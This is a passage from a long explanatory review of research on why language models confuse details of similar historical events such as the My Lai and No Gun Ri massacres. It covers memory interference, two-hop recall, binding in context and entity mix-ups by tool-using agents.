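Most of the drop in accuracy comes between the first two rows. The paper does not give the number of questions in each group, but the first group may be tiny, because a model that gets at most 26% right in the other groups is unlikely to answer every question correctly in a large one. Without that group, accuracy falls from 0.257 to 0.113. The results for 500 to 1,000 neighbors are missing.

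The count of neighbors is also a poor measure of overlap inside Qwen. The similarity scores came from a separate model, BGE-large, and the sentences were a sample of 20,000 from Wikipedia, not Qwen's training data. Any sentence that scored above 0.4 counted as a neighbor. In another experiment with BGE-large, Barman and colleagues had to raise the cutoff to 0.864 to exclude unrelated words, so many of these neighbors may have little to do with the question.

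The researchers also don't describe any control for popularity or for the kind of question. Questions about minor films might have many neighbors because Wikipedia has so many articles about films, and might be hard because the films are obscure. Accuracy would then fall as the number of neighbors rose, even without interference. To show interference, the researchers would have to check whether the wrong answers were true of the neighbors. They report that in a related test, 69% of Qwen's responses were wrong but of the right category. However, someone guessing would also name a director when asked for one, and the researchers themselves advise caution about this figure.

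The paper also contains a theorem that false recall is unavoidable in a certain class of memories. Its model is a classic experiment in which people study words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", and later remember seeing "sleep". Suppose a memory scores each item with a dot product and recognizes any item that scores above a threshold $\tau$. It recognizes each of the studied items by a margin of at least $m$. Now take a *lure*, an item $c$ that was not on the list, whose vector lies within a distance $\delta$ of a weighted average of the studied ones. With a query vector of length 1, its score satisfies

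$$f(c) \geq \tau + m - \delta$$

so the memory also recognizes the lure whenever $\delta$ is smaller than $m$. If the lure lies exactly on the average, no threshold can accept all the studied items and reject it.

The proof holds for memories of this kind, but it concerns recognizing whether an item was stored, which is a different task from dating No Gun Ri. It would apply to a model that accepts a fictitious massacre because the event resembles several real ones. A model that supplies a year has to choose among competing answers. A lure that lies exactly on the average of the real items can never score higher than the best of them, so a memory that returns only its top match would not favor the lure.

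Barman and colleagues, who declare a financial interest in Dynamis Labs, accept that a memory can avoid the theorem's result by adding an exact record or an outside check. When Qwen had the word list in its prompt, it never accepted a lure. The summary's claim that organizing memory by meaning makes false recall "inevitable" is therefore much broader than what they proved.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) has better evidence that overlap does harm, because its researchers controlled the overlap. They taught a model that various invented places were in real countries. Some of the names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random codes. After training on 10,000 new facts, the model forgot more of its earlier knowledge when the new names overlapped more with real ones in its original hidden states.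 Training on random codes caused little forgetting. However, the experiment measured forgetting, which does not always involve blending. A model that forgets which country Bergamo is in has blended the two places only if it gives Bergadena's country instead.

### Telling two events apart

Language models seem to keep most entities separate. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) collected hidden states from five models, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, for named people, places and organizations in about 160,000 sentences. They measured whether mentions of the same entity clustered together and apart from mentions of other entities. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 when different entities shared a name, and 0.66 to 0.8 when one entity had several names.

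The separation develops as the model processes the context. In Llama-2-7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at first but clearly separated by layer 8. Over the same layers, the model's score for shared names rose from 0.38 to 0.87. The method somewhat favored high scores, since it first reduced the hidden states to the 20 dimensions that best separated the labeled entities. But ordinary word vectors, which ignore context, scored much lower after the same reduction.

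Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B when organizations were founded and where they were headquartered, using different names for each organization. The model gave its most frequent answer 71% of the time when an organization's names were similar, but only 39% when they were very different. No Gun Ri also appears in English as Nogeun-ri, so a model might recall its details better under one spelling than the other.

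These results make it unlikely that a model treats My Lai and No Gun Ri as the same event. They don't rule out interference, because two vectors can be easy to tell apart and still overlap. Vectors with a similarity of 0.9 are 26 degrees apart, which is enough for a classifier to separate them, but the linear memory's output still contained nine parts 1968.

Sakata and colleagues tested whether better separation leads to better answers. They inserted an entity's hidden state into a prompt for Llama-2-13B and asked which of two names, such as San Diego or San Francisco, it referred to. The model was right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did slightly better on entities with better-separated hidden states, but the correlation was only 0.18, so separation accounted for about 3% of the variation.

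## When an answer must combine several facts

A model can represent My Lai and No Gun Ri separately in its hidden states and still give a wrong answer, because most questions require it to combine several facts. The answer to "Which officer was convicted over No Gun Ri?" must match an event, a kind of person and a verdict. Other questions require two lookups. If a question describes an officer without naming him and asks about his later life, the model must first identify him and then recall what happened to him.

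### Answers as sums

*Summing Up the Facts* measured which parts of a model push the right answer to the top and found that no single part is enough. The paper illustrates this with a program that has to recognize multiples of 6. Instead of memorizing them all, the program could add one point if a number is even, add one point if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5 points from the total. Only multiples of 6 then score above zero, although neither test can identify them alone.

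Apart from a rescaling step, a model's logits are sums of what each component adds to the hidden state at the last position. The output of an attention head is in turn a weighted sum over the tokens it reads. The researchers could therefore split the score of a candidate answer $k$ roughly as follows:

$$z_k \approx \sum_h \left(s_{h,k} + r_{h,k}\right) + \sum_l m_{l,k}$$

Here $s_{h,k}$ is what head $h$ adds from the subject's tokens, $r_{h,k}$ is what it adds from the relation's tokens, and $m_{l,k}$ is what MLP layer $l$ adds. A head is a *subject head* if its subject part averages more than ten times its relation part, a *relation head* if the reverse is true, and a *mixed head* otherwise.

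| Component | What it favors | Share of the right answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Details of the subject, whether or not the question asks for them | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many answers of the right type | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both, with extra weight on the right answer | 27% |
| MLP layers | Many answers of the right type | 30% |

The shares come from 106 short prompts about ten relations, such as the country of a landmark or the sport of an athlete. The main model was Pythia-2.8B, and the researchers found the same kinds of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still raised the score of "basketball". Relation heads raised the scores of much the same countries whatever the landmark.

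All four parts matter, but how much each one matters depends on the question. Cutting off the relation heads' direct contribution raised the model's loss (a measure of how little probability it gives the right answer) by 710% on questions about countries, but by only 11% on questions about the main nutrient in a food.

A sum like this could produce a blend. No court convicted anyone over No Gun Ri, but the invented scores below favor Calley:

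| Component | William Calley | An officer of the 7th Cavalry | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Relation heads | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Mixed heads | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MLP layers | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

If these are the only candidates, softmax gives Calley 61% of the probability, the unnamed officer 28% and "nobody" 11%. The name No Gun Ri adds almost nothing to Calley's score, which comes mostly from how well he fits the rest of the question. The question wrongly assumes a conviction, but it never mentions Calley, so the answer is still a blend.

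The arithmetic resembles the competition between prompt words that Sun and colleagues describe, but here each row is a component that researchers can measure and switch off. They have not done so for an error like this one. For all 106 prompts, the right answer was among the model's top ten, and it usually came first.

Still, the runners-up suggest how such an error could start. Albania ranked second to Italy as the country of the Colosseum, and Edinburgh, Manchester and Oxford followed Cambridge as Stephen Hawking's university. The researchers suggest that training does little to remove these near misses because softmax turns a clear lead in the scores into a very large lead in probability. Subject heads can also be wrong. One that supplies nationalities favored "Swedish" and "Sweden" as well as "Danish" for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr.

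Larger models may be less prone to this. In Pythia-6.9B, a relation head that attended only to the words "plays the sport of" still favored basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. Earlier layers had already copied information about the athlete to the word "sport", and when the researchers blocked that copying, the head favored the same sports for every athlete. If current models copy such information well, the name No Gun Ri could lower Calley's score even in the components that respond to "convicted". As of April 2026, it was still unclear how such signals divide among the words of a prompt, according to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*.

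### A wrong link in the middle

Suppose someone asks what became of the officer who commanded the unit at No Gun Ri. The model has to identify the officer and then recall what he did afterwards. This is a *two-hop question*, and the officer is its *bridge entity*.

If the model mistakes him for Captain Ernest Medina, who commanded C Company at My Lai, it can recall Medina's life perfectly and still give a false account. A court-martial acquitted Medina in 1971, and he left the Army. An answer based on Medina's life would give the other man the wrong company, the wrong war and a trial he never faced, and all of these details would be consistent with each other.

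One wrong link is therefore more likely than several independent errors to make all the details in an answer wrong. If a model gets each of five details wrong 10% of the time, independently, all five will be wrong in one answer out of 100,000. If all five depend on the same officer, and the model picks the wrong officer 10% of the time, all five will be wrong in one answer out of ten. The details in Claude Opus 4.8's version of the *Seinfeld* scene were consistent with one another in the same way.

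A count of blends should include such a cluster as one error. Several details from the same source event make coincidence unlikely, but one wrong link can produce them all. The cluster may be hard to trace if the answer never names the officer, because the reader sees only the consequences of that link.

### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

Models can also get two-hop questions wrong when they have both facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured how often this happens in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* They took questions for which a model could answer both steps separately, such as who wrote a book and when that author was born. The *compositionality gap* is the share of these questions that the model got wrong when the two steps were combined.

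| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion weights | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion weights | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

The gap shrank less and less as models grew, and it did not shrink at all between the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the instruction-tuned version of the largest Llama. These figures overstate the problem for someone who asks about history in plain English, because the models had to infer the task from ten examples. The figures also average over four tasks. Two concern facts about the world, and the others are arithmetic and translating a word's opposite into Spanish.

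Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked for the bridge entity inside the 3-billion-weight Llama by translating its hidden states into words, layer by layer. On the Spanish task, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish word. On questions about the birth year of a film's director, the model often reached the right year without the director appearing in the translated states, so it seems to have gone straight from the film to the year.

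This complicates the story about Medina. If a model goes straight from an event to the later career of its commander, it may never represent the wrong officer. The error would then be more like the one in the table of invented scores, with the words of the question favoring a familiar answer.

Language models can struggle to combine facts even when the prompt states them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion weights and most of them on a trillion tokens each. In the test, the prompt gives three birth years, three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and a question about one of the people whose birth year is not stated directly. The model has to answer without writing any steps. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

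Nearly every model scored within five points of that. Only the standard transformers with 8 billion weights did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage vanished once 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Every model scored at least 99% when a question needed only one statement and there was no unrelated text, so the models could find a stated year but struggled to connect two statements to reach it.

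Since the prompt contained all the facts, faulty storage cannot explain this. But the test does not directly measure how well models recall two facts from their weights. The test used random names for people, so no model could have learned a shortcut from one person to another, as the Llama model apparently had for films. The models had also been trained only to predict the next token, unlike the chatbots people use, and the strongest commercial systems are probably much larger.

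### Why the second lookup fails

It is hard to know whether a real model's training data included a combined question or something close to it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by training a small eight-layer model on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The training data included every fact on its own. It also included two-hop questions, but the researchers built these from only 95% of the facts.

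After long training, the model correctly answered new two-hop questions that combined facts it had seen in other two-hop questions. It also improved on questions whose first fact had never appeared in a two-hop question. When the second fact had never appeared in one, accuracy stayed near chance, although the model could state that fact when asked directly.

When a question concerns a single fact, the hidden state represents the final answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn it into output. In a two-hop question, the hidden state represents the bridge entity by that layer, so the upper layers have to look up a second fact about that entity. They learn to do this only for facts that served as the second step during training.

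The evidence for this is fairly strong. A simple linear formula predicted the last layer's hidden state from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, as expected if the upper layers compute more for those questions. Training the upper layers further on the missing facts, supplied as hidden states instead of words, also substantially improved results on the failing cases.

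The researchers' main remedy was a *looped* model, which runs the same four layers twice so the second lookup can use the same weights as the first. With a GPT-style model, accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions and to 84% when both facts were. On real facts from Wikidata written out as sentences, the same design scored 79% and 66%, respectively.

A second experiment makes the remedy look less dependable. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested models on questions whose bridge entities had never served as a bridge in training. Their ordinary looped model answered at most 1.2% of them correctly. One likely reason is that its training data had fewer two-hop sentences, about two per fact in the part of the world where they occurred, compared with about seven in the earlier experiment. Zhang and Chen note that looped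 models can succeed when trained on many more such sentences.

They then designed a looped model that converts the bridge entity back into an ordinary token before the second pass. When they scored only the answers during training, two of the three versions got almost every question right. But language models learn to predict every token of a text, and when trained this way, the best version's accuracy peaked at an average of 78% and then fell. It could still recall both facts as its accuracy fell, but it failed more often at the second lookup.

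If these results apply to history, a model might learn who commanded the unit at No Gun Ri and what he did later, and still fail to connect the two. Such failures might be more common for lesser-known events, because writers probably connect a famous officer's career to his battles more often than an obscure officer's, but this is a guess. Both experiments used small models, and neither paper reports whether the wrong answers were true of some other entity, as they would be if the model had blended facts about the two.

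### Overlap between the two steps

Storage in overlapping form may also affect how well a model combines facts. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to predict which two-hop questions a model would get wrong without asking them. For "birth year of the author of *1984*", they took the model's hidden states for two simpler questions, about the author of *1984* and the birth year of George Orwell. They subtracted the average for each type of prompt, because otherwise the type dominated the comparison. With only two vectors, $a_f$ and $a_g$, their measure of interference comes down to

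$$\frac{1}{2}\,\lvert\cos(a_f, a_g)\rvert$$

which is 0 when the vectors are at right angles and 0.5 when they point the same way or in exactly opposite directions.

The test included only questions whose two simpler component questions the model could answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions. Results for OLMo-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-14B were similar. Averaging within groups hides the variation between individual questions, so interference would predict a single answer less well than the correlation suggests. Even so, ranking individual questions by interference picked out the failures better than the model's overall error rate did.

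This is some of the best evidence that overlap does harm in pretrained models, but the vectors that interfere represent two steps of the same question rather than two similar events, such as My Lai and No Gun Ri. The researchers also did not vary the overlap to see whether accuracy changed, so something else that makes a question hard could cause both the overlap and the errors. To test for blending, someone could apply the same measure to pairs of massacres and check whether models swap details between the closest pairs.

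### Facts that are stored but not retrieved

All these experiments distinguish between storing a fact and being able to use it. For ordinary questions, this difference determines which remedies could work. A model that never stored the date of No Gun Ri needs a document that gives it, but if the model stored the date and still answers 1968, a better prompt might be enough.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used models' behavior to distinguish storing a fact from knowing it, so they could include commercial models. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the word before the answer and let it continue, or ended the passage with a question instead. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either version. To count as *knowing*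 the fact, the model had to be right more than half the time on each of four separate questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts by this standard. Without extended reasoning, they failed to recall 26–34%. The shortfall was much larger for facts from rarely visited pages:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-visited pages | Least-visited pages |
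|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Obscure facts were nearly as likely as famous ones to be stored in the model, but they were much harder to recall. Among Google's smaller Gemma models, the share of facts that were not stored at all fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, facts that were stored but could not be recalled accounted for a growing share of the remaining errors.

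This test may overcount stored facts. The passages are about 100 words long, which gives a model many clues for inferring an answer it never memorized. Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that seemed easy to guess, but they used another language model to judge which ones were.

The results fit overshadowing, since a rare fact overridden by a common one would look exactly like a fact that is stored but hard to recall, but they would also fit a fact that the model stored only weakly. The paper counts wrong answers without checking whether they are true of better-known subjects, so it doesn't show how many of the failures are blends. It does test whether the model stored the fact, which the overshadowing experiments did not. If a model completes the opening of an article on No Gun Ri with 1950 but answers 1968 when asked for the year without that context, it had stored the correct year and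 failed to retrieve it.

GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the source text, and 74% when it ran the other way. Reversed questions were no harder when the answers were multiple-choice. A model asked which massacre took place at a Korean railroad bridge might therefore recognize No Gun Ri in a list, but fail to recall the name without options to choose from and give a more familiar one instead.

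### What written reasoning recovers

The theorem of Ravfogel and colleagues suggests that a chain of thought should help with two-hop questions, because once a model has written the officer's name, it no longer matters whether its upper layers have learned a second lookup. Zhang and Chen's design imitates this by passing on the bridge entity as a token. The gaps are smaller for o4-mini and R1, as expected, but these models differ from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in more than their use of reasoning.

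Surprisingly, reasoning also helps with single facts, which don't need to be broken into steps. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to reason had stored but could not recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not stored, so it seems mainly to improve access to stored facts. It helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, recall of stored facts rose by 20.1 percentage points for obscure pages, compared with 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still failed on 11–12% of all facts.

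Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found similar gains on trivia questions. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 45.2% correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it, but a 1.5-billion-weight model gained less than one point from reasoning. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised GPT-OSS-20B's trivia score to 70%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the same training raised its score only from 25.5% to 27.6%.

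To find out why reasoning helps with single facts, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with filler. They repeated the words "Let me think." until the text was as long as the original reasoning, and then had the model answer. They used two sets of 1,000 questions:

| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
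| Filler of the same length | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Meaningless filler text produced most of the improvement in a single answer. Part of that may come from switching the model into its reasoning mode, but a single "Let me think." helped less than the long filler, so the extra computation matters too. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit shrank once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

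The content of the reasoning matters more when a model gets many tries. Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often at least one of up to 100 answers was right, and filler scored lower than real reasoning. They then took the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning and deleted any statement that gave away the answer. Giving the model this short list with reasoning turned off recovered most of the benefit. They call the effect *factual priming*, since related facts make the right one easier to retrieve.

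One example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name. A list of the first nine kings, which the model had produced itself, led it to the correct answer, Birendra. With filler in place of the list, it named the seventh king. This error attaches a true detail to the wrong item in a series, much like dating an election to the year of an earlier one.

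For No Gun Ri, a model might first recall the Korean War, the 7th Cavalry and the railroad bridge, which could then make 1950 easier to retrieve than 1968. This would have the same effect as adding the word "Korea" to the question, but the user wouldn't have to know which words to add.

### When a step in the reasoning is false

Priming is also risky because the model supplies the facts itself. If it begins by wrongly recalling that Captain Medina's company was at No Gun Ri, that mistake makes it more likely to mention Vietnam, 1968 and Calley next.

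Gekhman and colleagues looked for this by checking each fact in the reasoning with a version of Gemini that could search the web. They compared reasoning that contained no false statement with reasoning that contained at least one:

| Test | Right answers after accurate reasoning | Right answers after reasoning with a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

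Much of this gap could exist even if the false statements did no harm, because a model that knows little about a subject will make more mistakes in both its reasoning and its answer. To allow for this, the researchers compared the two kinds of reasoning within each question. They plotted the success rate after reasoning that contained a false statement against the rate after accurate reasoning, and the line through the points had a slope of 0.84 on one test and 0.86 on the other.

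They take a slope below 1 as a sign that the false statements lower accuracy. But random error in the measured rates also flattens such a line, and some of the rates rest on as few as ten answers. The false statements plausibly lower accuracy, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A better test would insert a false statement into otherwise accurate reasoning and see how the answer changes. To study blends, the inserted statement should come from another specific event, so that researchers could count how many more details from that event follow.

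Choosing only reasoning without false statements would have raised Gemini's accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But identifying the false statements requires a web search, and anyone who can search the web could look up the answer directly. It may be more practical to use the method in training, by rewarding models for accurate intermediate statements.

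Even when written reasoning is wrong, it can help a reader find the error. Suppose a model writes that Medina commanded the unit at No Gun Ri before reporting an acquittal in 1971. A reader can check the claim about Medina and reject everything that depends on it. If the model had reported only the acquittal, the reader would have to guess where it came from.

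## When the sources are in front of the model

Giving a model documents about an event often prevents errors of recall, but the model can still mix up details from the documents. With an article on No Gun Ri in the prompt, the model can copy the year instead of recalling it. The models that Hu and colleagues tested almost stopped confusing pairs of scientists once both profiles were in the prompt. But the Llama model in Chiang and Lee's study merged people of the same name even though its prompt contained Wikipedia passages about them. To copy the right detail, a model has to keep each detail attached to the event it belongs to, which researchers call *binding*.

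### How a model matches details to names

Suppose a user describes five massacres to a model, one sentence each, and then asks for the year of the No Gun Ri massacre. The model could use a *positional* mechanism, which relies on the order of the sentences. If No Gun Ri is in the third sentence, the model takes the year from the third sentence. It could also use a *lexical* mechanism, which relies on the name to find the year whose hidden state contains information about No Gun Ri.

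The lexical mechanism fails if the sentence gives the year before the name, as in "In 1950, soldiers killed refugees at No Gun Ri", because attention can't copy the name backward to the year. The model can instead use the *reflexive* mechanism, in which the name's hidden state picks up a pointer to the year and the model later follows that pointer.

All three normally lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated them by running a model on two texts and moving a hidden state from one run to the other. The example below applies their design to the five massacres, and some dates in the second text are deliberately false.

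| Sentence | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Babyn Yar, 1941 | Babyn Yar, 1941 |
| 2 | Oradour-sur-Glane, 1944 | No Gun Ri, 1968 |
| 3 | No Gun Ri, 1950 | Oradour-sur-Glane, 1944 |
| 4 | My Lai, 1968 | My Lai, 1950 |
| 5 | Srebrenica, 1995 | Srebrenica, 1995 |
| Question | Year of Srebrenica? | Year of No Gun Ri? |

The researchers take the hidden state of the last token in the second run, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. They insert it at the same place in the first run and see what the model answers:

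- 1944 means that the state held a position, since No Gun Ri was second in the second text and Oradour is second in the first.
- 1950 means that it held the name "No Gun Ri".
- 1968 means that it held a pointer to the token "1968".
- 1995 means that the inserted state had no effect.

An answer of 1968 could also mean that the state already contained the answer itself. To rule this out, the researchers used second texts whose answer did not occur in the first text. The model did not give that answer, as expected if the state held only a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first text. When they moved the state from one layer later, the model did give that answer.

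Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran such tests on nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using simple statements about, for example, which object is in which box. With 20 items, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last items. For items in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers followed the name or the pointer, and those that fitted none of the three mechanisms clustered around the item at the inserted position.

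The researchers summarized this in a formula for the score of item $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items that position, name and pointer pick out, and the weights $w$ set how much each one counts. The name and the pointer each raise the score of a single item. Position raises the scores of a bell-shaped group of neighboring items, and the bell's width, $\sigma$, is greatest in the middle of the list. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for a small Gemma model scored about 0.95. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than treating every item as equally likely.

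No Gun Ri is in the middle of the list of five massacres, where the positional signal is most likely to spread to Oradour and My Lai. It would spread less than in a list of 20, because the signal for middle items weakens as the list grows. The name also still points to the right year. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with the name or the pointer, the model consistently answered correctly, and in one test the Gemma model was right 98% of the time before any intervention. So the experiments explain how binding could fail, but they give little evidence of how often it does.

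The number of items matters more than the length of the text. When the researchers padded shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of the 20-item list, the results hardly changed. But with much more filler, about 10,000 tokens, the name had less influence and the positional signal nearly vanished for most of the first half of the list. A historian who pastes in five long articles may therefore have more trouble than one who pastes in five sentences.

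If a passage's position causes the error, the wrong detail should come from a neighboring passage, whichever event that passage describes. If the cause is a stored association, the detail should come from a well-known event, wherever the prompt mentions it. Shuffling the passages would distinguish the two causes, since only position errors should change with the order. The binding experiments can't show which cause is more common for real massacres, because they used arbitrary pairings that no model could have learned in training.

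### Agents that mix up what they have looked up

An *agent* is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a customer database before it answers. It often looks up several similar items, chooses one and describes it. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) studied errors in these descriptions. They call the chosen item the *anchor* and check each claim about it against its own records.

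A claim is a *phantom merge* if those records don't support it and it fits at least one of three types. The examples imagine an agent that has chosen No Gun Ri after reading files on several massacres:

| Type | Where the detail comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entity misattribution | Another item the agent looked up | 504 people died |
| Constraint-to-anchor projection | A condition in the user's request | The user wanted a massacre that led to a conviction, so the agent reports one |
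| Anchor-slot fabrication | Neither of these, and it contradicts the anchor's record | It happened in 1952 |

A claim with no identifiable source that contradicts nothing in the record counts as "pure hallucination" and is left out. Only cross-entity misattribution resembles a blend. If $\text{Obs}(e)$ is what the agent has seen about item $e$, a claim $c$ about anchor $a$ is of this type when

$$\text{Obs}(a) \not\models c \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Obs}(e) \models c \ \text{ for some } e \neq a$$

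where $\models$ means "supports". This is slightly broader than a blend, since a claim that the anchor's record doesn't support might still be true.

Zhu and colleagues tested four open models on shopping tasks and on customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telecom company. The table gives the share of runs with at least one phantom merge and, in parentheses, the share of the faulty claims that were cross-entity:

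| Domain | Mixtral-8x7B | Gemma-4-31B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 16.5% (4%) | 0.4% (0%) | 2.5% (4%) | 3.1% (69%) |
| Airline | 34.0% (0%) | 4.5% (0%) | 5.1% (0%) | 18.6% (26%) |
| Telecom | 11.7% (0%) | 0.6% (63%) | 27.4% (100%) | 54.1% (100%) |
| Shopping | 33.0% (11%) | 41.7% (3%) | 26.8% (2%) | 46.8% (30%) |

The rates range from 0.4% to 54.1%, so no single figure describes agents in general. The shopping rates are high partly because the researchers chose runs that involved several items, and they describe the set as enriched for phantom merges. In most of the faulty shopping claims, the agent stated a condition from the user's request as a fact about the product. In historical research, that would be closer to accepting a false premise than to blending two events.

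The telecom results are better evidence of blending. Every faulty claim by Qwen and Llama was cross-entity, and Qwen made at least one in over half of its runs. But Gemma, on the same tasks, did so in under 1% of its runs. Since Qwen's and Llama's errors were all of one type, one recurring situation in the telecom tasks could have caused most of them, in which case the rate would be a poor guide to other kinds of documents.

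An agent can also complete its task but misdescribe the result. Depending on the model, 30–56% of the shopping runs that ended with the right product contained a phantom merge. Similarly, a test that checked only whether an agent had found the right massacre would not detect a wrong death toll in its summary.

People labeled the shopping runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Astra labeled the runs in the other three domains in two passes, and people checked 50 runs for each combination of model and domain. Zhu and colleagues report no disagreements in the checked sample after reconciliation, but this doesn't show how often the first labels were wrong.

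### Finding and correcting the errors

Zhu and colleagues also built a detector, which reads the agent's hidden state just before the agent writes the detail in question. A linear formula, trained on labeled claims, estimates the probability $p$ that the claim is a phantom merge. A second measure approximates what the model's remaining layers would do with that hidden state. It adds up the probability, $\pi$, that they would give to words for the relevant attribute, such as "price" or "color". The risk score is

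$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log \pi$$

The researchers tested the method on 274 shopping claims, of which 156 were phantom merges. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty claim scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, was 96.2%. Each measure alone reached about 89%, and the best outside method reached 82.9%. FActScore, which gave a perfect score to the merged biography of the two Dick Hanleys, reached 58.2%, not much better than chance.

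About two-thirds of the test claims shared a sentence template with the training data, but the detector still scored 95.0% on the rest. It did best on shopping, while in the other three domains the linear formula alone was more dependable, at 83–94%. The test also left out pure hallucinations, so it doesn't show whether the detector can distinguish a correct claim from an invented one. The detector needs the model's hidden states, so only someone with access to the weights can use it.

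After a detector flags a claim, the correction method looks up the attribute in the anchor's own record. If the record has the right value, a small model rewrites the claim to match. Otherwise the method usually deletes the claim. It never changes the anchor. For No Gun Ri, it would replace 1968 with 1950, but it might delete a death toll of 504 if the record gave no figure.

On shopping, the method cut the share of affected runs from 51.4% to 6.2%, and the corrected answers had 80.7% as many claims as the originals. The 80.7% compares total numbers of claims, so it isn't the share of correct claims that survived. In a comparison of different detectors on shopping, the versions that left 95–96% of runs free of errors kept only 62–63% of the correct claims. Zhu and colleagues measured the remaining errors with their own detection procedure, supported by manual spot checks, so the 6.2% may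 leave out errors that the detector tends to miss.

Results in the other domains depended on what the records contained:

| Domain | Affected runs before | After correction | After deleting every flagged claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 20.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Retail | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Telecom | 52.4% | 47.6% | 1.6% |

Correction barely helped on telecom, where the errors were mostly cross-entity. Deleting the flagged claims worked, but it left only about half as many claims. This is discouraging for history, where the record often lacks the detail readers most want.

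The method also can't help if the agent chose the wrong item. If someone asks about No Gun Ri and the agent opens the file on My Lai, every claim in its answer may match that file. In a diagnostic test in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), agents always chose the right tool, but those that acted without further checks used it on the wrong person or record in roughly a quarter of runs.

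### Retrieving the wrong event

Many systems choose the documents automatically, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The system cuts a collection into short passages and converts each one into a vector. It also converts the user's question into a vector, finds the passages with the most similar vectors and pastes them into the prompt. Because this method selects passages by similarity, it can retrieve passages about events that resemble the one in the question.

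Splitting the documents into short passages makes this blending worse. A passage from an article on My Lai might read, "The soldiers fired for several hours. Most of the dead were women, children and old men." It contains no name or date, and apart from the length of the shooting, it would fit No Gun Ri equally well.

*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from a search of 362 nondisclosure agreements, which are nearly identical apart from details such as names and dates. Over 95% of the passages that a standard system retrieved came from the wrong agreement. When a question named the company Evelozcity, for example, the top passage came from another company's contract.

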